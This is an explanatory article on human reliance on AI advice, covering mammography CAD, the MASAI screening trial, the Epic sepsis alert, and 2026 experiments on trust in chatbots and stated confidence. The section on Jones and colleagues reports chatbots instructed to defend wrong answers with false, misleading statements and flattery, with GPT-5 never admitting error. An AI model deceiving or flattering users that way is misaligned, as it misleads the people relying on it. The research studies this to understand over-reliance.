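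*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reports a test whose results can be adjusted for this. Nineteen radiologists read 120 cases with and without CAD. In 31 of the cases, a cancer had appeared after the original readers passed the mammogram as normal. With CAD, the radiologists identified the cancer in 42% of readings of these cases, up from 32%, but they also recalled healthy women in 24% of readings, up from 17%. In the test, CAD led to two extra false recalls for each extra cancer found.

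In the earlier example of 10,000 women, the same changes would lead to about five more cancers being detected and nearly 700 more false recalls, or about 140 for each extra cancer detected. That is close to the 157 recalls per extra cancer estimated from real clinics. The match is partly luck, because the cancers in the test were unusually hard to see. But it suggests that a test set can give a reasonable indication of how many false recalls to expect in practice, if somebody reweights the results to match the people who will be screened.

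Reweighting can't correct for changes in how radiologists work. In many early clinical studies, each radiologist recorded a reading without CAD, then immediately another with it. Anything she added the second time counted as a gain. This design can't show whether knowing that marks were coming made her examine the film less carefully the first time, since both readings would be affected. It also doesn't show what happens on a busy day, when a radiologist might look at the marks first.

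The absence of a mark may also do harm. Lehman and colleagues cite a large reader study by Taplin in which radiologists were less likely to judge a visible abnormality suspicious if the program had not marked it. These abnormalities had no calcifications, the feature the program detected best. People can easily take the absence of a warning as advice that a place is safe, although the instructions for ImageChecker gave no reason to do so.

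### The defenders' replies

Several radiologists disputed the 2007 findings with evidence of their own. In a one-year study of 12,860 women at a breast center in Texas, Timothy Freer found 20% more cancers with CAD and no harmful rise in recalls, according to AuntMinnie's *Microcalcifications can't escape CAD-enhanced mammography*. If screening finds about four cancers per 1,000 women, the 20% increase amounts to only eight or nine cancers.

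A larger study, by Matthew Gromet at a practice in North Carolina, covered nearly a quarter of a million mammograms, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Breast screening trial favors computer-aided detection* (2008). One radiologist with CAD was more sensitive than two radiologists without it, and recalled fewer women than the two did but more than a single radiologist without CAD. This is an argument for replacing one radiologist with the program where two normally read every mammogram, as in much of Europe, but a weaker argument for CAD where one radiologist normally reads alone.

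According to Health Imaging's *Breast CAD Sharpens Mammo Practice*, Robyn Birdwell, a radiologist in Boston, thought the clinical evidence still favoured CAD on balance. She also acknowledged that dismissing so many marks was annoying and that having so many might make cancers harder to see. Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008), in *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, expected CAD to become more important if its designers dealt with such problems.

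Sensitivity can understate how many more cancers radiologists find with CAD, because extra cancers that would not have come to light within the year also count in the total. Suppose radiologists find 80 cancers and another 20 come to light within the year, which makes their sensitivity 80%. If with CAD they also find five slow-growing cancers that would not have come to light for two years, they find 6% more cancers, but their sensitivity rises only to 81% (85 out of 105). This doesn't explain CAD's results in the two large studies, however, because the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms hardly changed in either.

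Applied Radiology's *Why CAD is here to stay* reports that many radiologists said they would not read mammograms without the program, despite the doubts about its effectiveness. Their experience gave them little chance to find out whether their confidence was justified. A radiologist remembers the cancer that a mark helped her find, but she seldom learns whether she would have found it anyway, or whether she passed over another one because it had no mark.

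Lehman called CAD "a story of getting ahead of ourselves" in an interview for AuntMinnie's *Study raises new doubts about value of breast CAD*. The FDA moved such programs to a lower risk class in 2020, but with conditions. According to the text in Innolitics' *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)*, developers must show that the device improves readers' performance in the population it is meant for. They may show this with a reader study, so a device could still improve performance in testing but not in clinics.

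### How readers respond to wrong advice

An experiment can show more directly how radiologists respond to wrong advice, because the experimenters decide which advice is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale running from normal to highly suspicious. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product, but the experimenters had written the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

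The last column is a calculation from the other two, assuming that both apply to those 40 mammograms.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Someone who copied every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time, but the inexperienced radiologists did worse. They followed most of the wrong suggestions and didn't follow a fifth of the right ones. Like the doctor with the dengue program, they lacked a way to tell good suggestions from bad ones. The most experienced group was much better at resisting wrong advice, but still did hardly better than copying.

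The gap between the two columns reflects more than automation bias. Right suggestions probably widened it by helping some radiologists, and the mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read. The conditions also encouraged reliance on the system. A radiologist who started with no idea how accurate it was and then saw ten right answers in a row could reasonably expect the next to be right about 92% of the time. The error rate then rose to 30% without warning. A wrong category also does not always mean a missed cancer, since two neighbouring categories may lead to the same treatment.

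*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* avoids the first problem by having nine readers look at the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel), inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. With the AI, the number of unremarkable ratings fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced readers.

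Experience protected readers from wrong advice in both studies, and completely in this small one. That doesn't mean inexperienced readers should work without help, since in principle they also have more to gain when the advice is right. But *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system*, a test of early CAD, found that sensitivity rose by about three points for breast specialists and by slightly less for trainees.

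Hospitals often justify pairing a radiologist with AI by arguing that each will catch the other's mistakes. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, notes that recent studies cast doubt on this. The radiologist is most likely to catch the AI's errors if she forms her own view before seeing the AI's, as the instructions for ImageChecker required. This takes extra time, and hospitals often adopt AI to save time.

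### The MASAI trial

Current AI readers can mark places on an image and also give the whole mammogram a risk score, which a screening service can use to decide how much attention each mammogram gets. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested this in routine screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results.

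Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, the AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the AI also marked suspicious findings for them, as Lund University explains.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. An interval cancer may be new, or the radiologists may have missed it.

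| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Earlier reports from the trial found 44% less screen-reading work for radiologists and 29% more cancers detected, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

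MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that screening with AI was not much worse than screening with two radiologists. The researchers had decided in advance that the interval cancer rate must be no more than 20% higher with AI. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the AI passed narrowly. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the 12% as a reduction in cancer diagnoses in the following years, but the trial did not establish a reduction, because a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

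The gain in sensitivity is better supported (p = 0.031), though what it means for the women is less clear. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. Given the two sensitivities, screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, which agrees with the reported 29% increase. Screening therefore found about 75 more cancers in the AI group, but only about 11 fewer appeared in the two years afterwards.

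The two groups were random halves of the same population, so the control group probably had about as many cancers. Most of the other 65 or so were presumably still undetected after those two years. Some would have turned up at a later screening, perhaps at a more dangerous stage, and finding those early is the purpose of screening. Others might never have caused harm. Telling the two kinds apart would take many more years of follow-up, and the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

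The control group also limits how far the trial's results apply to other countries. An American clinic where one radiologist reads each mammogram would not save any second readings. American radiologists also recall far more healthy women, with a false-positive rate of more than 8% in the study by Lehman and colleagues, compared with 1.5% in MASAI. An AI that leaves recalls unchanged in Sweden might therefore not do so in the United States.

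### What a randomised trial adds to a reader study

In a reader study, radiologists know they are being tested, and their decisions don't affect anyone. The share of cancers is also usually far higher than in a clinic. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, studied how such a high share affects radiologists by using equal numbers of mammograms from women with cancer and healthy women. In ordinary screening, the share is closer to 1 in 200. Reader studies are still useful because they are quick and every reader sees the same cases, so researchers can compare novices with specialists.

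A randomised trial measures the combined effect of the AI and the radiologists using it. If radiologists in MASAI read a mammogram less carefully because the AI had given it a low score, any cancers they missed as a result count against the AI group, and any time they wasted on false marks adds to that group's measured workload. The researchers didn't need to foresee either problem. The trial also follows women after the decision, so it can count interval cancers, whereas a reader study has to use cases whose outcome is already known.

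The women were randomly assigned to groups, so differences between the groups are unlikely to come from age, risk or the quality of the hospital. The studies of CAD in American clinics had to adjust for such factors statistically, and could adjust only for those that had been measured. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) quotes Ignacio Miranda Gómez, head of a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, who counts randomisation, size and the real-world setting among the trial's strengths.

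However, a trial gives less insight into causes. MASAI changed the number of readers and the information they saw at the same time, so it can't separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the marks. It also doesn't show whether individual radiologists relied on the AI in the right cases. The average result can be good despite a fair amount of over-reliance, as long as the advice helped more often than it misled. The result applies to the program as it stood in 2021 and 2022. When the final figures appeared, MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

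### The Epic sepsis alert

Screening services in Sweden had a randomised trial to consult before adopting AI widely, but hundreds of American hospitals installed the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone outside the company Epic had published a thorough test of it. Epic sells electronic health records, and the model uses the data in them to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis and alert staff. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and early treatment saves lives.

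Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) externally validated the model on 27,697 patients who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

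*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports an AUC of 0.63 for Epic's sepsis model. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from studies at three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model also missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised frequent false alarms.

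Epic disputed the study, partly over the reference standard. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but objected that it defined sepsis by billing codes. A billing code shows that a hospital charged for treating sepsis, but it is a poor guide to the hour when the illness began. An analysis based on billing codes would therefore count an alert as a success whether it came early enough to be useful or after doctors had already started giving antibiotics.

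Michigan's patients may also have differed from those at Epic's three sites. In later tests, results varied widely between hospitals. The meta-analysis combined three studies covering 922,754 patients or stays and found an average AUC of 0.65, close to Michigan's. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83, which matches the top of Epic's range. Epic's figures could therefore have been accurate for the sites that produced them but misleading for other hospitals.

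An editorial published with the Michigan study called for external validation of such models before hospitals use them widely, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, a large improvement. The study also found marked differences between institutions, a low positive predictive value and a heavy alert burden, and it advised each hospital to validate the model locally.

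A sepsis alert can have a high AUC and a low positive predictive value, for the same reason as in mammography. Suppose 70 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and an alert catches 80% of them but also goes off for 15% of the rest. Staff get 56 correct alerts and about 140 false ones, so 71% of the alerts are false. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review, therefore recommends reporting sensitivity and positive predictive value at the threshold a hospital would use.

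The results also depend on how researchers score the model's estimates, which it updates repeatedly during a patient's stay. They can score each patient once, for example by the highest estimate, or score every estimate separately. The model has many more chances to raise a false alarm for a patient who stays three weeks than for one who stays two days, and a single score per patient does not show how many false alarms the nurses had to answer.

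### Silent trials

Before staff rely on a model, a hospital can run a silent trial of it on its own patients. The model receives live data and produces advice as it would in normal use, but nobody treating the patients sees it. Researchers store the advice and later compare it with what happened to the patients.

A test on old records can accidentally give the program information it would not have had in time, because a stored record usually includes results that arrived late, such as a laboratory result delayed by six hours. In a silent trial, the program has to work with the data available at that moment, including missing values and typing errors. The hospital also learns how many alerts its own staff would receive on an ordinary night and can set the threshold accordingly.

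Hiding the advice in a silent trial also prevents it from influencing the outcome that researchers use to judge it. Once the system is in use, an alert might lead a doctor to give antibiotics early, and the patient might never develop sepsis. The alert would then look like a false alarm in the record, so more effective alerts may make the program look worse.

Because staff don't see the program's advice during a silent trial, the trial can't measure whether the advice helps. It can't show whether a nurse would still read the 50th alert of the week, or whether a doctor would change the treatment or stop checking patients who had no alert. It also raises an ethical question if the program warns of a danger that staff have missed and a researcher notices in time to act. Researchers need to decide beforehand whether they would step in, even though doing so would spoil part of the comparison.

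A silent trial of computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms, with the marks hidden from radiologists, would have recorded the software's correct marks on overlooked cancers and its thousands of false marks, much as the tests on stored films did. It would not have shown that radiologists who saw the marks would find about as many cancers as before.

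## Conversational AI: whether people learn which advice to trust

Radiologists who used CAD for years seldom found out which marks had helped them, so experience did little to correct their opinion of it. People who ask a chatbot about a tax rule or a rash often don't find out whether its advice was right either. In 2026, several research groups tested what people learn about a conversational AI by using it. The results depended heavily on whether participants found out the correct answers.

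### Five conversations with one adviser

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments. Each participant first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, choosing between two answers and rating their confidence. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. Participants got about half the questions right, no better than guessing.

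Participants then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot for up to five minutes each. They knew it only as "an advisor" that might not always be correct. The researchers had told the chatbot which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false statements. On the first four questions, it was always right, right half the time, or always wrong, depending on the group. On the fifth, it always contradicted the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant adopted its answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after every conversation, and others never did.

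| Experiment | People advised by the chatbot | Fifth question | Told the correct answers? | Followed a chatbot that had been always right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | One they were unsure of | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 students | One they were unsure of | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 106 students | The right answer they were surest of | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
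| 3 | 97 students | The right answer they were surest of | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | 140 adults | One they were fairly sure of, right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

Participants followed the chatbot with the better record more often when they learned the answers, but a chatbot's record made no detectable difference when they didn't. The always-wrong chatbot's lead of 48% to 38% could easily be due to chance, because the margin of error on the difference is about 20 points with so few participants.

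In the third experiment, the chatbot's fifth answer was always wrong, and it argued against a correct answer that participants had given with 95% confidence on average. Of those who had seen the chatbot get all four earlier answers right, 67% gave up their own answer, which is not a sign of good judgement. Feedback had correctly taught them that the chatbot was reliable, and this made them easier to mislead when it failed.

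Participants in the first experiment knew that the chatbot had been wrong all four times and rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% switched from their own answer. Someone convinced that the chatbot was always wrong would never have switched. However, participants were very unsure of their own answer, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance.

Participants were also poor at working out why the chatbot was wrong. They thought it about equally likely that its errors were accidental and that somebody had instructed it to mislead them.

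### One-line hints and human advisers

In the third experiment, another 217 students saw a one-line hint instead of having a conversation. The hint was labelled as coming from an AI assistant and named either A or B as the correct answer. Students who got feedback on the correct answers followed an always-right source 25% of the time and an always-wrong source 6% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%.

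A good record therefore helped a bare hint in much the same way as it helped a chatbot. Conversation also made advice more persuasive, whatever the source's record. A chatbot that participants knew had always been wrong still persuaded 21% of them, nearly as many as a hint from a source that had always been right.

The fourth experiment compared the chatbot with human advisers and gave all participants feedback. Across all five questions, participants ended up with the chatbot's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time, including questions on which they and the adviser agreed from the start. In the first conversation where participant and adviser disagreed, before either adviser had a track record, the chatbot persuaded 83% of participants and the human persuaded 50%.

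On the last question, participants followed the chatbot 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% of the time if it had been right on half the earlier questions. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, which is not a significant difference. These results don't establish that people judge machines by their record and humans by something else, because the human advisers were other participants with no special knowledge. The researchers assigned them an answer to defend, and on 48% of questions it was not the one they had chosen themselves. Even when defending a right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the chatbot. A participant who heard a bad argument for a right answer had some reason to think the adviser was lucky.

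The experiment also differs from those in which people received identical advice under different labels, because here the advice itself differed and had no label. The chatbot's messages were about four times longer than the human advisers', and 94% of the participants who talked to it recognised it as an AI. Participants with a human adviser did no better than chance at guessing whether theirs was an AI, and those who thought it was were about as easy to persuade as the rest (51% and 47%). The difference between the advisers therefore probably came from what they wrote.

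### Why participants didn't learn without feedback

Participants who never saw the correct answers could still detect some bad arguments. On the first four questions of the third experiment, the chatbot persuaded them 81% of the time when it argued for a right answer and 48% of the time when it argued for a wrong one. But those who had rejected several wrong answers were no more sceptical on the fifth question. They seem to have concluded that the chatbot was wrong about those questions without concluding that it was unreliable.

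This is more reasonable than it sounds. If a person and an adviser disagree and the person isn't told the correct answer, either could be wrong. Even when participants were at least 90% confident in their answers, they were wrong 45% of the time, so their own opinions were a poor standard for judging anyone else's.

The design also removed a clue that people normally have, namely how often an adviser agrees with them. A user who answers 70% of two-option questions correctly will agree with an always-right adviser 70% of the time and an always-wrong one 30% of the time, and may notice the difference within a dozen questions. Jones and colleagues arranged for the chatbot to agree with every participant on exactly two of the first four questions, regardless of how accurate it was. They acknowledge that this could have prevented learning, and that earlier experiments with simpler advice found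 some learning without feedback. Their result applies most clearly to people who know too little about a subject to judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them.

A good argument may not help in that situation either. Jones and colleagues combined the four experiments to compare how persuasive the chatbot's right and wrong answers were when its record could not affect the result. The chatbot was about equally persuasive whether right or wrong among participants who had been 50% confident, but about 17 points more persuasive when right among those who had been 90% confident. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no better at resisting persuasion, though those who enjoyed effortful thinking were.

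The study has other limits. The finding about missing feedback comes only from students at one American university, because every participant in the experiment with older adults received feedback. Participants earned no money for correct answers. Five short conversations in one sitting may be a poor guide to months of use, and each question had only two possible answers, one of which was correct. Most importantly, the chatbot was instructed to defend whatever it was given. An ordinary chatbot makes mistakes without being instructed to, and might hedge or contradict itself in ways that users could learn to recognise.

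### How much can a user find out?

These results suggest that using an adviser teaches people how reliable it is only when they find out how its advice turned out. If a chatbot's code doesn't work, a programmer who runs it often finds out within seconds. Someone who takes its advice on diet or a career may wait years for the result, and by then many other things will have affected it. Almost any treatment would seem to work on a rash that clears up by itself.

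Suppose a user asks a chatbot 200 questions in a year and learns the correct answer to ten of them. Even if she feels she knows the chatbot well, she has only ten cases as evidence of its accuracy. A chatbot that is right 70% of the time has a 15% chance of getting at least nine of those ten right. The ten are also unlikely to be typical, because people can most easily check answers in subjects they understand, which are the subjects where they least need advice.

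High initial trust makes this worse. Most participants followed the chatbot from the first conversation, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to be wary at first and to trust it more as it proved reliable. A perfect record raised its success only from 83% to 90%, which was not a significant change. One alternative comparison, which allowed for how often the chatbot was arguing for the right answer, did show a gain. If trust starts high, users mostly need to learn about the chatbot's failures from experience, and without feedback they may never do so.

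### Learning to read stated confidence

Some AI systems give a confidence figure with each answer. A user can learn from these figures even if they are wrong, as long as they are wrong in a consistent way. For example, if answers given with 90% confidence are right 70% of the time, she can learn to read 90% as 70%.

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether 200 people could learn when to trust an AI's advice. On each of 50 trials, participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, saw the AI's choice of the most numerous colour and its stated confidence, and judged whether the choice was right. They then learned whether their judgement was correct. The colours were equally numerous, so the stated confidence was the only useful information. The AI was right half the time in every group, but its pattern of confidence differed between groups.

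| AI's stated confidence | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (high when it was wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Participants learned to correct for an overconfident or underconfident AI, but had much more difficulty when the AI's confidence was reversed. In that group, 44% of participants still got at most 60% of the last 20 trials right, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups.

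Li and Steyvers describe the learning with an equation. If *c* is the confidence the AI states and *v* is the participant's estimate of the chance that it is right, then

log(*v*/(1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c*/(1 − *c*)).

Here *b* is the participant's general trust in the AI and *w* is how much weight they give its stated confidence. With *b* = 0 and *w* = 1, they accept every stated confidence as accurate. After each trial, both numbers change in proportion to the participant's error, much as trust in the pasteurising plant changed with each fault. The two can change at different speeds, which Li and Steyvers estimated from participants' answers.

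At the start, a typical participant had a *b* of 0.60 and a *w* of 0.69, so she expected the AI to be right 65% of the time when it stated 50%, and 89% of the time when it stated 90%. Suppose an overconfident AI then states 90% and is wrong. At that group's learning speeds, *b* falls to about 0.19 and *w* to about 0.59, so she now expects the AI to be right 55% of the time when it states 50%, and 82% when it states 90%. One confident mistake therefore also lowers her trust in answers the AI gives with less confidence.

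Conditions in the experiment were unusually good for learning. Participants got feedback within seconds, and the confidence figures separated right from wrong answers so well that a perfect observer could have scored 97%. When an AI's confidence has little to do with its accuracy, users cannot learn from that confidence which answers to trust.

### Feedback that leaves beliefs unchanged

Even regular feedback doesn't always change what people say they believe. In the experiment in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people used a simulated AI assistant to find grammatical errors, plan a day's travel and answer questions about pictures. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the data, which cover 240 people and ten trials of each task, in *The Belief Update Gate*. On every trial, participants decided whether to use the AI's answer, learned whether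 it was right, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right in future.

Participants did not change their rating after 67.3% of the 7,200 trials. Biswas and colleagues compared the changes with a benchmark, a running count of successes and failures that treats a participant's starting belief as if it came from a number of earlier cases. On average, ratings moved about half as far as the benchmark. The ratings that did change moved 95% as far as the benchmark on average.

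The typical participant usually left the slider where it was rather than adjusting it a little every time. When she did move it, the change was about the right size on average. This doesn't show that people are good at updating once they start, because counting only the changed ratings raises that average. Participants were more likely to change a rating when a result surprised them, such as when an AI they thought highly of failed.

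Some of this could reflect how people use the slider. Somebody whose belief falls from 70% to 68% may not bother to move it, which would look the same in the data as not learning. But small unreported changes should eventually add up to one worth reporting, and some participants never moved the slider in 30 trials. Their ratings were about 30 points from the AI's real accuracy at both the start and the end of a task, while the gap for other participants shrank from about 31 points to 21. General attitudes to automation, knowledge of AI and enjoyment of effortful thinking did not predict whose ratings stayed flat during a task.

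### When experts reject right answers

Participants in these experiments had little skill at the task, whereas *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied highly skilled people in two trivia tournaments. The 23 experienced players formed nine teams and chose from 16 AI agents over 24 games. In one part of each game, a team agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer.

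The teams' own first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and an AI teammate picked at random was right 59.4% of the time. Their final answers were 81.7% right, better than the 77.6% a team would have scored by always picking the better of its two AIs, so the players were adding knowledge of their own.

The experts made few mistakes about whom to believe. When their first answer was wrong and an AI had the right one, they failed to adopt it 3.9% of the time. When their first answer was right, they abandoned it for an AI's wrong answer 1.7% of the time. Gor and colleagues conclude that experts under-rely more than they over-rely, but these rates represent only about 20 mistakes of the first kind and 10 of the second in 1,440 decisions.

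Under-reliance rose to 64.5% when one AI gave the team's own wrong answer and the other gave the right one. The overall rate was 3.9%, so this can have happened in at most about 6% of the cases where an AI could have helped. Gor and colleagues call it confirmation bias. But trivia questions have many possible wrong answers, so two sources will seldom give the same one by chance, and a team has good reason to believe an AI that agrees with it. The 64.5% rate covers only cases where the shared answer was wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence if the same misleading clue led both the AI and the team to their answer.

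The confidence scores were much less useful than those in the experiment with coloured dots. Each AI had its own scale, and players who chose an answer by comparing scores were right 52.3% of the time. Explanations that cited clues from the question were more helpful. When the two AIs disagreed, the share of times teams picked the right one also rose over the rounds, from 27% to 75%. Teams got regular feedback from seeing which of the AIs' quick answers won or lost points.

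In another part of the game, the AIs could answer without asking, and a team could only silence them for the rest of the game. Eight of the nine teams gained points by doing so. The exception was a strong team that silenced its AIs too readily and lost points the AIs would have won.

### An AI that corrects a human adviser

People often receive an AI's advice through a professional who uses it. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) examined how trust changes when the AI visibly catches the professional's mistake. In the simulation, 157 people played students planning a semester with a human adviser. For half the groups, the adviser overlooked an invalid course. Depending on the group, he later found the mistake in a rule book, learned of it by asking an AI to check the plan, or was alerted by an AI monitoring the conversation.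 Every student ended up with a valid schedule.

Participants who saw a mistake rated the adviser lower on expertise, integrity and benevolence, and were less willing to use him again. They trusted the AI about as much when it had caught a mistake as when there had been none to catch. Trust in the adviser seemed to fall least with the monitoring AI, but the difference was not significant, and the study was too small to show whether it was real.

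Kim and colleagues suggest that people hold the human adviser responsible for the outcome. Part of the result may have a simpler explanation. When an adviser is usually reliable, one failure changes an estimate of its accuracy much more than one success does. Participants had just seen the human fail and the AI succeed, and most of them probably expected the AI to succeed. The AI was also never wrong in this experiment, and each participant saw it work only once. A long series of corrections might raise trust in the AI.

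### From one kind of question to another

A chatbot answers questions on almost anything, so users have to guess how well its record on one subject applies to another. Suppose it is right 95% of the time on the familiar questions that make up nine-tenths of a user's requests, and 60% of the time on the rest. Its overall accuracy is 91.5%, and a user who expects that accuracy everywhere will trust its answers to unusual questions far too much.

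The third experiment by Jones and colleagues shows how this can go wrong. The chatbot answered four questions correctly, but the fifth was unrelated, so those successes were relevant to it only as evidence of general competence. Most participants relied on that evidence and gave up a right answer. They might have been more careful if the last question had obviously belonged to another field, but all five came from the same mixed set.

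The trivia players distinguished between subjects. Teams silenced their AIs up to 30% more in games on themes where the AIs did badly, such as music and spatial reasoning, and let them answer on literature and military history. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had good functional specificity. The players also had advantages that most users lack, including years of practice at judging what makes a question hard and a score that changed as they played.

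Biswas and colleagues checked whether the same people ignored feedback in all three tasks (grammar, travel and pictures). Participants whose ratings stayed flat in one task were more likely to have flat ratings in another, but many had them in only one. A person's willingness to learn about the AI on one task therefore does not reliably predict how they will respond on the next.

People may also want different things from an adviser when its role changes. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 people compared three AI advisers on everyday moral dilemmas and most often preferred one that reasoned from their own values but recommended the opposite choice. That preference weakened when they considered using the advisers for new tasks. The share who wanted none of the three was 12% for an adviser they would only consult and 38% for one that would act on their behalf. These were stated preferences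 about hypothetical tasks, and there was no correct answer to check the advice against, so they show caution about giving an AI more control rather than a judgement of its accuracy.

### When the model is replaced

XCON's programmers added about two rules per working day, and each change made the system's past record a little less relevant. The company behind a chatbot can replace the whole model at once. Jones and colleagues used a February 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for their first three experiments, but OpenAI had withdrawn it by the fourth, so they switched to an August 2025 version of GPT-5.

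The two models behaved differently on the same questions. GPT-4.5 flattered participants in 40% of conversations and GPT-5 in 8%. When arguing for a wrong answer, GPT-4.5 made misleading statements 66% of the time and GPT-5 84%. GPT-4.5 admitted its error in 4.6% of the conversations where it was defending a wrong answer, usually after the participant objected. GPT-5 did not do so in any of its 702 conversations. A user might have learned that GPT-4.5 sometimes admitted a mistake when pressed, but she would have taken GPT-5's persistence under the same instructions as a sign that it was right.

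What people learn about one AI's stated confidence can also harm their judgment when they first switch to another, and the harm would be greater for those who had learned it better. Li and Steyvers did not switch anyone between AIs, but their equation allows an estimate of the effect. By the end, participants with the overconfident AI had a *b* of about −1.9 and a *w* of about 2.8. Someone with those values who moved to the standard AI would expect an answer given with 60% confidence to be right about 32% of the time, and would reject it. In that experiment, the standard AI's answers at 60% confidence were right about 96% of the time.

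She shouldn't throw away everything she knows, since a new version usually has something in common with the old one. The benchmark Biswas and colleagues used suggests counting the old record as a smaller number of cases. Suppose the old model was right in 90 of 100 cases, and the new one is right in 3 of its first 5.

| How the user treats the old record | Estimate of the new model's accuracy |
|---|---|
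| Counts it in full | 93/105, or 89% |
| Counts it as 10 cases | 12/15, or 80% |
| Ignores it | 3/5, or 60% |

The right discount depends on how much the model has changed, which the user can seldom judge. She may not even know it has changed if the product keeps its name and appearance. Each of these estimates also requires her to find out which of the new model's first five answers were right.

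## Medical chatbots: from examination scores to trials with users

Patients who ask a chatbot for medical advice seldom learn whether its earlier answers were right, so they depend on tests run by others. Most of those tests have used examination questions and written cases, on which language models now do very well. Studies in which patients or doctors used the models often found much smaller benefits. A large trial that followed patients for two weeks found no significant difference in their outcomes.

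### What a benchmark score measures

MedQA, the most widely used medical benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions from licensing examinations for doctors. A typical question describes a patient's age, symptoms and test results in one paragraph, then asks for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step. The question writer has already selected the relevant facts, put them in medical language and made sure that one option is right. The score therefore measures how well a model connects findings with a diagnosis or treatment, but not whether it would ask about a missing symptom or whether a frightened patient would understand its answer.

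HealthBench is closer to ordinary use than examinations are. Models reply to written health conversations and earn points for meeting criteria that doctors wrote. OpenAI, which developed the benchmark, reports that its o3 model scored twice as high as its earlier GPT-4o. But the conversations are fixed in advance, so the scores don't measure whether a patient would act differently after reading a better reply.

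### Ten scenarios and 1,298 people

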